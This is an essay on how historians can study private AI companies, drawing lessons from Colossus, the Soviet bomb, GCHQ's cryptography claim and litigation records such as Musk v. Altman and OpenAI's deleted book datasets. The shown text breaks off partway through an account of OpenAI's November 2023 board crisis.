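In the usual account of Hiroshima, President Truman weighed an invasion of Japan against the bomb and chose the bomb as the lesser evil. *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2013) notes that Henry Stimson, Truman's former secretary of war, put his name to an influential article in 1947, when criticism of the bombing was already loud. Historians then looked for the moment when Truman made the choice. Several settled on a single memo as the record of "the great decision", according to Not Even Past, a history site.

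Planners had assumed for years that they would use the atomic bomb if it worked, and they meant to invade Japan as well as bomb it. Many people made smaller decisions about targets, fuses and dates. Declassified files do not support the idea that the bomb's use came from one deliberate decision, and Groves wrote in his 1962 memoir that Truman's part was essentially one of "noninterference".

In a later interview with the American Institute of Physics, AIP's *Q&A* (2026), Wellerstein said he began with Truman's journal entry from July 1945, which says that the target would be "a purely military one". He asked what would follow if Truman believed what he wrote, then went through every documented exchange between Truman and the bomb's planners, without assuming there were briefings that left no record. He found no contemporary evidence that Truman saw the final order to attack, which Stimson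 and General George Marshall approved. He concludes that Truman realized only after the bombing that Hiroshima was a city, and did not know that a second bomb was coming.

The argument depends on how much can be inferred from missing records, and Wellerstein concedes that Truman must have had conversations that nobody wrote down. He replies that earlier historians filled those gaps with whatever seemed sensible in hindsight, and that the surviving evidence mostly shows a president outside the operational planning. That makes his reading plausible but doesn't prove it. Whether or not he is right, his habit of checking that each original document supports the quotation is useful, because later writers keep citing books from the 1980s and 1990s, written when access was new, without checking them. Someone writing the history of an AI release could easily make a similar error by finding the chief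 executive's approval and treating it as the decision, when the staff had been committed to a date for months.

### Colossus and the history of computing

In about 1971 Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle, was collecting documents on the origins of the computer when a colleague asked why he had left out Alan Turing. Randell then tried to find out what Turing had done in the war. *A Turing Enigma* (Randell, 2012) describes how little there was to find. A biography by Turing's mother said only that he had worked at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and that nobody had ever revealed what the work was.

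Randell's first leads came from print and from letters. Jack Good, a former colleague of Turing, had already published a list of early computers that included a British machine of 1943, described as "classified, electronic", with about a thousand valves, but hardly anyone had noticed it. Tommy Flowers, the Post Office engineer who led the construction, wrote to Randell that the machines were still secret but confirmed that they were electronic and digital. Randell wrote a confidential draft and sent it to everyone he quoted, asking for corrections and permission to publish. Donald Michie, another wartime codebreaker, replied with far more detail, including the machines' name, Colossus.

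Randell then asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to declassify them. Heath refused in January 1972 but promised an official history, which would also be secret. For some time, Heath's letter was the only unclassified official document Randell knew of in which the government in effect admitted that Britain had built an electronic computer during the war.

The secret came out in stages. In 1974 a retired officer, F. W. Winterbotham, revealed in *The Ultra Secret* how much the Allies had read of German messages. Ultra was the name for the resulting intelligence. The book gave Randell a reason to try again. In October 1975 the government released captioned photographs of Colossus, and let him interview the engineers on condition that he said nothing about codebreaking. He presented the results at a conference in Los Alamos in June 1976.

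Before the release, historians had generally accepted the American ENIAC, completed about two years after Colossus, as the first electronic digital computer. As far as Randell (1980) could determine in *The COLOSSUS*, the British machines never came up even in the long American court case over the ENIAC patents, despite its mass of testimony. The release changed historians' view of which machine came first much more than their view of which machines influenced later ones. Colossus was a special-purpose machine that did not store its program in memory, and most later builders followed a design that came from the ENIAC group.

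The engineers Randell interviewed were recalling events from thirty years earlier without any files, and some had tried hard to forget them. Secrecy had also kept them from knowing what the others did. "I got to know more about it than they did," he told the BBC, in *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. He asked each person's colleagues similar questions and recorded which interview each fact came from, which exposed contradictions. For example, Flowers thought the physicist Wynn-Williams was among the first people he met at Bletchley, in February 1941, but Wynn-Williams said he had not joined the work until November.

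The method also cast doubt on a story told by Lord Halsbury, who had funded early British computers. He had written that a wartime meeting between Turing and the mathematician John von Neumann was decisive for the modern computer, but he could not remember where he had heard this. Michie thought he was right, but Randell found nobody who had attended such a meeting and ended up disinclined to believe the story. Official captions also needed checking. The government wrote that Turing's earlier work had its "full influence" on the design of Colossus, but Max Newman, who had set the requirements for the machine, recalled no conscious dependence on that work.

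Purchases left traces even when the designers wrote little down. Flowers's team drew circuits freehand and kept few documents, but it had to get its valves from the Ministry of Supply. One engineer remembered that after yet another request for a couple of thousand, an official asked what on earth he was doing with them all. An outsider reading the order book would have seen that somebody was building very large electronic equipment, but not what it was for.

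Staff dismantled eight of the ten Colossus machines at Bletchley and the last two in about 1960, when they also burnt the drawings, according to *Did Turing collaborate on the Colossus?* in Communications of the ACM. The article rejects the popular story that Churchill had ordered the machines' destruction. One of the original engineers had compiled the secret history that Heath commissioned, and the engineer Tony Sale found it "absolutely essential" when he set out to rebuild Colossus in 1993.

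Another record survived because Williams broke a rule by taping an unplanned evening session at Los Alamos, where Randell and the Colossus engineer Allen Coombs answered questions for several hours. Williams (2018) admits in *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* that he hid the microphone in his briefcase. In 2016, Randell rediscovered a transcript in his files that contained a passage missing from Williams's tape. He and Williams traced the passage to a second recording by one of the organisers.

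### A priority claim from GCHQ

Bletchley's successor, GCHQ, kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for longer. Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first. Public-key cryptography removes that step because anyone can lock a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman followed with the RSA method in 1977.

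In December 1997 GCHQ released a paper by its mathematician James Ellis, who had died a few days earlier. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, summarises the paper's claim that GCHQ had found both RSA and the Diffie–Hellman method first. Ellis had shown in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found something very close to the Diffie–Hellman method in 1974. Some later short accounts merge these dates. For example, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* puts all of the British work in 1973.

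GCHQ's claim to have invented public key cryptography first has held up because more evidence followed, although it invited suspicion by relying on papers only the agency had held. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes six papers written between 1970 and 1987, and reports that Diffie accepted the claim to parallel invention. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ much later published two of Ellis's original papers from 1970. The American National Security Agency has also released a closely similar copy of Ellis's history under freedom of information law, so GCHQ's copy is not the only source for the text.

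As with Colossus, the disclosure changed the account of who made the discovery first but barely altered the history of its influence, because the encryption that spread across the internet came from the published work. AI labs may make similar claims. If a company announced in 2040 that it had an important training method years before a rival published it, a historian would have to ask for dated files with good provenance, preferably with a copy held elsewhere.

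### The Soviet bomb after 1991

For most of the Cold War, Western writers on Soviet nuclear weapons relied on official Soviet statements, vague military journals and whatever the American government chose to release. David Holloway, who began studying the subject in the 1970s, concentrated on prewar Soviet physics because scientists had published a lot in that period. He compared himself to the drunk who looks for his wallet under the lamppost because that is where the light is. In the late 1980s he became able to write to the scientists and interview them, and he twice visited Sarov, the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos. His *Stalin and the Bomb* came out in 1994.

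Before the Soviet project's intelligence reports were declassified, the best Soviet account was a 1967 biography of Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, by his former deputy Igor Golovin. Golovin had interviewed people who knew Kurchatov well, and he emphasized Kurchatov's scientific intuition. In a 1994 note on his sources for the Cold War International History Project, Holloway explains that the declassified reports showed Kurchatov had been reading detailed intelligence on the Manhattan Project, which was often the source of that apparent intuition. Kurchatov could not tell his staff, many of whom believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. The witnesses were honest and agreed with one another, but they were wrong because Kurchatov had controlled what they knew, so more interviews with them would have only repeated the error.

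Rhodes also used the new material in his second book, *Dark Sun* (1995). According to passages reproduced in *Notes on Dark Sun*, Kurchatov mentioned about 3,000 pages of new intelligence in September 1944, and a physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

Opening the files also changed historians' view of how fast the Soviet Union had built its bomb. Americans were shocked when it tested one in August 1949. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway points out that Kurchatov had first promised a bomb for 1947, so the test was well behind the Soviet schedule.

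Holloway was wary of documents that officials released one at a time. The KGB gave Russian historians about 300 pages on atomic espionage while the most important state archives stayed closed. Historians therefore learned about the spies' role sooner and more fully than about much of the rest of the Soviet bomb project, and the KGB presumably had no objection to that emphasis. In 1992 a ministry had the journal issue containing the documents withdrawn because it feared that two of them might help other countries build a bomb, but copies still reached researchers.

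Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, claimed in his memoirs that Niels Bohr and other leading physicists had knowingly given the Soviet Union atomic secrets. During the dispute that followed, a report to Stalin on a Soviet physicist's visit to Bohr in November 1945 became public. To test this document, Holloway compared Bohr's recorded answers with the Smyth Report and found that Bohr had not gone beyond what the American government had already published. He also had the visitor's own account and the recollections of Bohr's son, who had been in the room.

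Historians also used rival countries' files. American intelligence questioned German scientists who returned from the Soviet project in the 1950s, and some of those interviews are now open. Historians still do not know for certain how Stalin responded when Truman told him at Potsdam in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon. Truman recalled Stalin hoping he would use it against Japan, the British foreign secretary recalled only a "thank you", and Stalin's interpreter remembered a silent nod.

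Near the end of his research, Holloway considered waiting for more documents but decided to publish. A Russian commission later released many more. In 2018, assessing his own work, he said they would change some details of the book but not the fundamental story.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even an open archive would leave out what the builders knew how to do but never wrote down. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh, and Graham Spinardi call this tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that this knowledge is essential to building a bomb. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, a country that wanted the weapon again would have to reinvent part of it, even if it had every document.

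In The Independent, they gave the example of the physicist Eugene Wigner, who advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the material existed. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not expected. The Soviet case partly fits this pattern. Kurchatov's team chose to copy the American plutonium bomb, about which it had detailed intelligence, and still had to close its first production reactor for a year. But the Soviet Union also lacked uranium in 1945 and had a ruined economy, so the delay is weak evidence about the role of tacit knowledge.

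For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie interviewed people who designed and used missile guidance systems. He found that the people most confident in a missile's accuracy were those, such as programme managers, who relied on the accuracy figures but hadn't produced them. The engineers who produced the figures had doubts about them, as did hostile outsiders. A historian interviewing staff at an AI lab should therefore ask how closely each person was involved in the tests they describe, since an executive may describe a safety test with more confidence than the person who ran it.

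AI labs also have plenty of unwritten skill, such as judging from a loss curve whether a training run is going wrong. Agent logs may capture some of it, since an agent has to put its instructions and commands into text, but an engineer's reason for distrusting a result may not be recorded anywhere.

### What carries over to private AI companies

| Technique | How historians used it | With a private AI lab |
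|---|---|---|
| Triangulation | Putting the same questions to several Colossus engineers | Works now, if the witnesses had separate knowledge |
| Budgets and purchasing | Staff numbers at Los Alamos, valve orders for Colossus | Works partly now, through suppliers of chips and power |
| Rivals' archives | American interviews with scientists back from the Soviet project | Needs access to a competitor's or a government's files |
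| Physical remains | Photographs and a rebuilt Colossus | Buildings are visible now, but weights need the lab's consent |
| Reading what was withheld | Comparing the Smyth Report with its security rules | Shows that a subject is sensitive, seldom why |
| Revising after each release | Rechecking old citations against new files | Needs somebody to keep and open the files |

Of these historians' methods, interviewing is the most applicable to AI, and it is better done now than in thirty years. Randell's practice of sending a draft to everyone he quoted would also work well, because people correct a wrong account more readily than they volunteer a new one. Interviews have a limit, however, because colleagues at a lab may all have learned what they know from one person, as in the Kurchatov case.

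Purchasing records may be more useful for studying AI than they were for Colossus. A lab cannot make its own electricity grid or, in most cases, its own chips, so other companies hold part of the record. But it is hard to tell from the quantities what the purchases were for, as the puzzled official at the Ministry of Supply found.

Rivals' files are a less promising source for the history of AI. Much of the Soviet evidence exists because governments spied on one another, questioned one another's scientists and archived the results. Companies learn about competitors mainly by hiring their staff, which spreads knowledge without producing an organized record. Governments that watch foreign labs may hold more comparable files, but those would be classified too.

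Historians can find what AI companies have left out by comparing one system card with the next. For the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, they also have the rules for what could be published, so they can tell which omissions were for security and which were Smyth's own choice. No AI lab has published comparable rules, so a missing figure might reflect competition, safety, a copyright worry or an embarrassing result.

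The largest difference is in whether records survive and become public. Carbon copies helped preserve the American bomb papers. A company that keeps its messages in one system can delete every copy with a single retention setting, except those that employees or outside parties have saved. Private companies also have no deadline for opening their records.

State archives open less readily than this contrast suggests, and historians who rely on them opening unprompted may wait a long time. President Obama ordered in 2009 that "No information may remain classified indefinitely", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Bomb Power*, but Wellerstein notes that nuclear secrets have no expiry date and are exempt from mandatory declassification. Colossus became public after a persistent professor and a retired officer's book had made official silence awkward, and the Soviet files opened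 because the state was collapsing.

One method needs a company's cooperation but no publicity. Heath's refusal in 1972 led an engineer to compile a secret history while his colleagues were still alive, and it proved useful two decades later. A lab could likewise commission a secret history from a historian who can read its chat threads and interview people on the losing side of an argument, then seal the result for twenty years. It would share the faults of Hewlett's work, because the employer would control access and perhaps the wording. Those faults would matter less if the historian listed the documents behind each statement and the lab preserved them with the text, so that later readers could check both.

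## What lawsuits preserve and what they distort

Few labs are likely to commission a sealed history of themselves, but the leading ones are sued repeatedly, and a lawsuit can force them to disclose files that no historian could get by asking. Lawyers choose which of these papers come out in order to win an argument, so anyone who uses them needs to understand how they were selected.

### From a private message to a public exhibit

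In American federal courts, a company must keep relevant documents from the moment it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. Its lawyers normally send staff a notice, called a litigation hold, telling them to stop deleting documents. Destroying evidence in breach of this duty is called spoliation. If a judge finds that a company deleted messages to keep them out of court, the judge may let the jury assume that the messages would have hurt the company's case.

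Discovery covers any unprivileged document that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. The lawyers negotiate search terms and a list of custodians, the people whose files they will search. Lawyers also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in sessions called depositions. Most of the material exchanged stays confidential. A document usually becomes public only if a lawyer attaches it to a court filing and the judge declines to seal it, or if the judge admits it as an exhibit at trial.

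A judge's practical arrangements can greatly affect what a lawsuit preserves or distorts. Elon Musk, who helped start OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned the non-profit mission he had funded. He also sued Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California told the lawyers in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. She gave Musk and OpenAI 24 hours each to present their cases and Microsoft eight. She also barred evidence about settlement talks and, unless the trial reached punitive damages, about anyone's wealth.

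Another of her rules helps with triangulation by requiring witnesses to stay out of the courtroom until they had testified, so that they could not adjust their accounts to each other's. This worked only partly, because the press covered the trial closely and the court offered live audio from 4 May, according to its notice *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026).

### What Musk v. Altman made public

The documents came out in two waves. Briefly's *Diary entries, text messages, and late-night emails* reports that more than 100 documents were unsealed on a single day before the trial, and Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) describes reading thousands of pages by mid-January. The trial exhibits followed from late April. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes them one by one, and readers can find the filings themselves under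 docket number 4:24-cv-04722.

The exhibits give many of the reasons for OpenAI's early decisions that corporate filings leave out. In November 2015, before the launch, Musk suggested to Altman that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably work better than a non-profit alone. By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and one proposed share table gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever 11.01% each. Brockman and Sutskever then wrote to Musk that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as a person). In the same message they told Altman that they did not understand why the CEO title mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

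All of these records were written at the time, before the writers knew that the company would be worth owning. A term sheet from August 2018 advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

The exhibits also bear on how publication narrowed. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to "start being less open" as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." Seven years before the GPT-4 report withheld its methods, and long before OpenAI had a product to protect, at least one founder expected the company to become less open. The email doesn't show that this view decided what went into the GPT-4 report, which other people wrote after OpenAI had changed greatly.

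Brockman's private journal is the most unusual item. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI litigation, the unsealed material on Brockman shows that becoming a billionaire was one of his motives. Musk's lawyers also quoted entries from 2017 in which Brockman worried about the honesty of promising to stay a non-profit. OpenAI responded by publishing longer passages and accusing Musk of quoting selectively. A journal is strong evidence of what its writer was thinking at the time but weaker evidence of what he decided, since people use journals to try out ideas that they later drop. A historian would want to read all the entries from 2017 rather than only the passages the two legal teams chose.

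Private messages can also mislead because the sender wrote them for a particular reader. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk "You're my hero" and said he didn't think OpenAI would have happened without Musk, according to pretrial documents reported by Fortune (2026). Altman was also asking Musk to stop attacking the company in public, so he had good reason to flatter him, and the message may not show how much credit he really thought Musk deserved.

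On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the time limit was three years and that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed with the jury and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, so a historian would be wrong to say that the court cleared them of it or to treat Musk's account as proven.

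The documents may not settle the point either. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no conclusive evidence and quoted the judge's view that the trial depended on whom the jurors believed. Because the jurors decided the case on the time limit for suing, nobody outside the jury room knows whom they believed on the other questions.

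### What lawyers leave out

The time limit also affected which documents became public. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted to show that Musk had known enough to sue years earlier, which presumably explains why the exhibits include so many of his own posts and messages. In one, from September 2020, he wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. As a result, the trial record is unusually detailed about what Musk knew and when, a subject most histories of the company would cover in a few pages.

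The exhibits contain much less about research. Those from the first days include the lease on an office building, several years of rules for charitable funds, and a thank-you letter for four Teslas. OpenAI's research appears mostly in passing, as when its 2017 tax return mentions a system that beat the best human players at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. Musk was suing over control and money, so neither side had much reason to submit technical records such as training logs.

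Even a litigant who wants technical records may not get them. In a separate case, Musk's companies X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the agreement that put ChatGPT on the iPhone, and they asked for OpenAI's source code. Magistrate Judge Hal Ray refused in January 2026 because he found the code irrelevant to whether Apple had unlawfully excluded xAI's chatbot (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2026). He added that anyone seeking such sensitive material must first try to get the information another way. The plaintiffs also wanted OpenAI to search the files of Jan Leike, who had led much of its alignment work until he left in May 2024. OpenAI called this a fishing expedition because Leike had not worked on the Apple project, and 9to5Mac's account suggests that the court agreed. That may be sensible in an antitrust case, but it keeps the papers of one of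 OpenAI's most important safety researchers closed.

Accidents also affect the record. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*, reported for Law360 that Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination on 30 April, which opened the way to wide-ranging evidence about his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI. The number of exhibits about the bid therefore partly reflects that missed objection, not just the bid's importance.

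This selection is less harmful than most on the points in dispute, because each side will produce what the other leaves out. That makes exhibits much better evidence than a company's own account of itself. But it doesn't help with subjects that both sides prefer to avoid, or with the many that neither side cares about.

### The deletion of Books1 and Books2

The copyright cases against OpenAI have revealed some of how it handled training data, including its deletion of two book datasets. *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling by the district judge in charge, contains the fullest public chronology. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, a website that offers free copies of copyrighted works. OpenAI turned them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022.

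OpenAI's lawyers first explained the deletion in a March 2024 letter, which said it was "due to their non-use". They repeated this to the court in April. In January 2025 the authors' lawyers questioned Michael Trinh, an OpenAI lawyer whom the company had chosen to testify on its behalf. Trinh said legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and OpenAI's lawyer then told him not to answer further questions about it.

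That June, OpenAI tried to replace the two 2024 documents with versions that no longer mentioned non-use. At a second deposition in July, Trinh named people who had taken part in the decision, but again followed instructions not to discuss the reasons. Five days later OpenAI's lawyers wrote that they did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons for the deletion.

On 24 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost its privilege over its 2022 communications about the deletion. She gave three grounds: OpenAI had disclosed one of its reasons, had kept changing its position on what was privileged, and had put its own good faith at issue by denying that it had infringed copyright wilfully. A finding of wilful infringement can raise the damages to $150,000 per work.

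Stein set her order aside on 6 February 2026. He reasoned that OpenAI had not waived privilege by saying that nobody was using a dataset, because that statement reveals no legal advice. He found the company's later statements "inartful" but thought it had consistently claimed privilege over the legal advice itself. He also held that a company can deny wilful infringement without claiming that it acted in good faith. But he criticised OpenAI's lawyers for stopping Trinh from answering a question about facts that were not privileged.

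| Question | What is public | What remains closed or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Where the books came from | Library Genesis, in 2018 | Who approved the download |
| When OpenAI deleted them | Mid-2022 | The exact date |
| Who took part | Employees and outside lawyers | What they told one another when seeking or giving legal advice |
| What the datasets contained | OpenAI recovered versions and gave them to the authors' lawyers | Whether they are complete, which the authors dispute |
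| Why OpenAI deleted them | "Non-use", which OpenAI later tried to withdraw | Whether legal risk was a reason |

OpenAI could spare the datasets because it wasn't using them, but that doesn't explain why somebody deleted them in mid-2022. Text takes up little space, and a company may want to check later what it trained on. The lawyers' involvement makes legal risk an obvious suspicion, though company lawyers also review routine deletions. For now, historians can safely say that OpenAI took legal advice before deleting the datasets and has offered no reason for the deletion that it is willing to defend in court.

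Wang has seen more than the public because she read a sample of the documents in private before deciding that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. That exception removes privilege from communications that help to commit or hide a crime. Her decision reveals little about the motive, since it rested largely on the fact that the discussions about deletion came after the alleged piracy.

The trial may not reveal much more. To keep its privilege, OpenAI promised not to argue that its staff believed their conduct was lawful. Historians would like to know what the staff believed, but the company now has a strong legal reason not to discuss it.

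The case also shows how the law can encourage labs to destroy records. ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out that Wang treated the deletion as possible evidence of wilful infringement, while another judge, William Alsup, had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library. Alsup's June 2025 ruling came three years after OpenAI's deletion, so it cannot explain it, but it gives labs a reason to delete such datasets in future.

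### Messages that delete themselves

Courts have looked most closely at automatic deletion in the antitrust cases against Google. For years, many chats between Google employees disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and Google left that choice to employees even when it had a duty to preserve evidence. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing the litigation over Google's app store, found that the company had failed in this duty and had meant to keep the chats out of court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, criticised the same practice but declined to punish it because doing so would not have changed his decision. These findings concern Google's app store and search businesses, not Google DeepMind, but a historian of any part of the company should ask which chats survived.

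The allegations against xAI go further. In a brief in the Apple case, OpenAI (2026) cites a sworn statement by xAI's former finance chief, who worked there from April to July 2025. He said that senior leaders discussed business almost entirely on the messaging app Signal, that Musk set his messages to disappear within a week, and that executives used shorter settings for more sensitive information. These claims remain allegations, made by a witness who now works for OpenAI and cited in a brief written to persuade. When OpenAI asked xAI to admit the practice, xAI denied it, saying that it knew of no such messages. But the brief quotes a Delaware judge who concluded in 2022, in the dispute over Musk's purchase of Twitter, that people around Musk had probably let relevant Signal messages delete automatically. If the finance chief is right, this loss is worse than random loss because the most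 important conversations disappear first.

Courts can also make a company keep records that it would otherwise have destroyed. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI, as part of the copyright litigation, to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The parties later agreed to end the general duty as of 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. There should therefore be an unusually full record of what people asked a chatbot during a few months of 2025, although the order did not cover some business and education accounts. Social historians would learn a great deal from the logs, but users never agreed to that use, the logs are not public, and the duty to keep them will not outlast the litigation.

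Conversations with chatbots can become evidence. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in New York that Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a fraud case, could not withhold documents he had produced with Claude while working out his defence. Heppner had used the chatbot on his own initiative and later sent the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's terms gave Heppner no good reason to expect confidentiality. The ruling left open a different result when lawyers direct the work, and it does not bind other judges. But many executives now draft and argue with chatbots, and the logs may preserve some of the doubts they would once have written in a private notebook, as Brockman did.

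### The tobacco archive

Historians got far more from lawsuits against the tobacco industry. The 1998 settlement between American states and the cigarette companies required the companies to publish documents they had handed over in litigation. The University of California, San Francisco, now hosts more than 14 million of these documents in a searchable archive.

Allan Brandt's *The Cigarette Century* (2007) and Robert Proctor's *Golden Holocaust* (2011) use the industry's papers to compare what the companies knew about smoking and cancer with what they told the public from the 1950s onwards. The collection covers several rival firms, so researchers can check one company's account of a joint meeting against another's. They can also ask questions that didn't interest lawyers at the time. Proctor, for example, traced the historians the industry had paid to help with its defence.

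This is possible because the tobacco companies had to publish so much of the material they had handed over, including routine memos that no lawyer ever showed a jury. The public exhibits in Musk v. Altman, by contrast, are mostly what the lawyers chose to use. A Minnesota court also released about 39,000 documents that the tobacco companies had tried to withhold as privileged. It applied the crime-fraud exception, the same argument that failed in the dispute over Books1 and Books2. The tobacco archive still has gaps, since it depends on what litigants asked for and what the companies had kept.

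AI litigation could produce a similar collection only if a settlement or a court required publication. In the first large copyright settlement, Anthropic instead agreed with a group of authors to destroy the pirated files it had downloaded.

### How to cite an exhibit

1. Find the exhibit itself and save a dated copy, because lawyers, not the court, posted many of the Musk v. Altman files. Summaries contain slips. The Verge describes an email of August 2016 as being about a donation of computing "from OpenAI", although the rest of the exchange shows that the donor was Microsoft.
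2. Give the case number, the exhibit number and the date of release, and look for duplicates. Altman's proposal of June 2015 for an AI lab is both Exhibit 5 and Exhibit 502.
3. Record the stamp that lawyers put on each page, called a Bates number, which usually identifies the party that handed the document over. One Slack message from November 2023, the month OpenAI's board fired Altman, has a stamp with Sutskever's name, so it came from him and not from the company.
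4. Read the whole thread, note any redactions, and check whether the other side filed a longer version.
5. Say who is speaking and in what role. A lawyer alleges something in a brief, a witness swears to it and a judge finds it, and these are very different kinds of support.
6. Separate authenticity from truth. In July 2018 Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, passed on a rumour that some DeepMind staff were meeting in a London café without their phones. Her email is good evidence that she had heard the rumour, but not that the meetings took place.
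7. Look for later rulings. Somebody who cited Wang's order of November 2025 without Stein's reversal would report that OpenAI had lost a privilege that it still has.

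## Weighing testimony: the firing of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as its chairman. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take Altman back. Historians have more evidence about this decision than about almost any other at an AI lab, because most of the people involved have since described it, several under oath. But some of these accounts depend on others, so counting witnesses would make many claims look better supported than they are.

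The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors with no shares in the company. The independents were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. They and Sutskever decided to fire Altman.

### The sources in order

The announcement that OpenAI (2023) published that Friday gave the board's reason in one sentence: after "a deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. The announcement is good evidence of what the directors were willing to say publicly, and of how badly they misjudged what would follow. They expected a "seamless transition" under Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and wrote that Brockman would keep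 his job, but he resigned the same day.

Reporters had little else to go on at first. O'Brien (2023) wrote for the Associated Press that a review "found" Altman had not been consistently candid, which makes the board's opinion sound like the result of an inquiry. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) repeated the phrase and added possible reasons through the afternoon. Outsiders soon offered their own explanations for the firing. Fortune (2023) quotes Vinod Khosla, an early investor, who blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'", a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Khosla was not on the board, so his remark is mainly evidence of how an angry investor saw the decision.

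Messages sent during those days are better evidence, and litigation later made some of them public. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that when Altman asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", she answered, "Sam this is very bad". More than 700 of about 770 employees also signed a letter to the board threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. The letter shows that the staff were nearly united in public. It is weaker evidence of what each of them thought of Altman, because they signed in view of their colleagues and many hoped to sell shares in a deal that the firing had put at risk.

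A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to investigate the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI released a summary of the findings. WilmerHale concluded that the firing followed a loss of trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but had not conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

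OODA Loop (2024) wrote that OpenAI had not published the underlying report. The summary mentions only briefings to the committee, while OODA Loop says the lawyers submitted a report, so a historian should first ask whether a full written report exists. The two public versions of the findings also differ slightly. The written summary describes a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, but Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that it was between the board and "Sam and Greg", according to Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

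The investigators' main finding also matched what management had said before anyone investigated. The day after the firing, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices, and called it a breakdown in communication. Lightcap may have been right, but readers can't see the evidence behind the finding.

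In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner gave the first detailed account by a director. She said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Fortune). She also said that two executives had complained to the directors about Altman in October 2023 and had sent screenshots to support their complaints. By then she had faced six months of public criticism, and she was defending her own decision.

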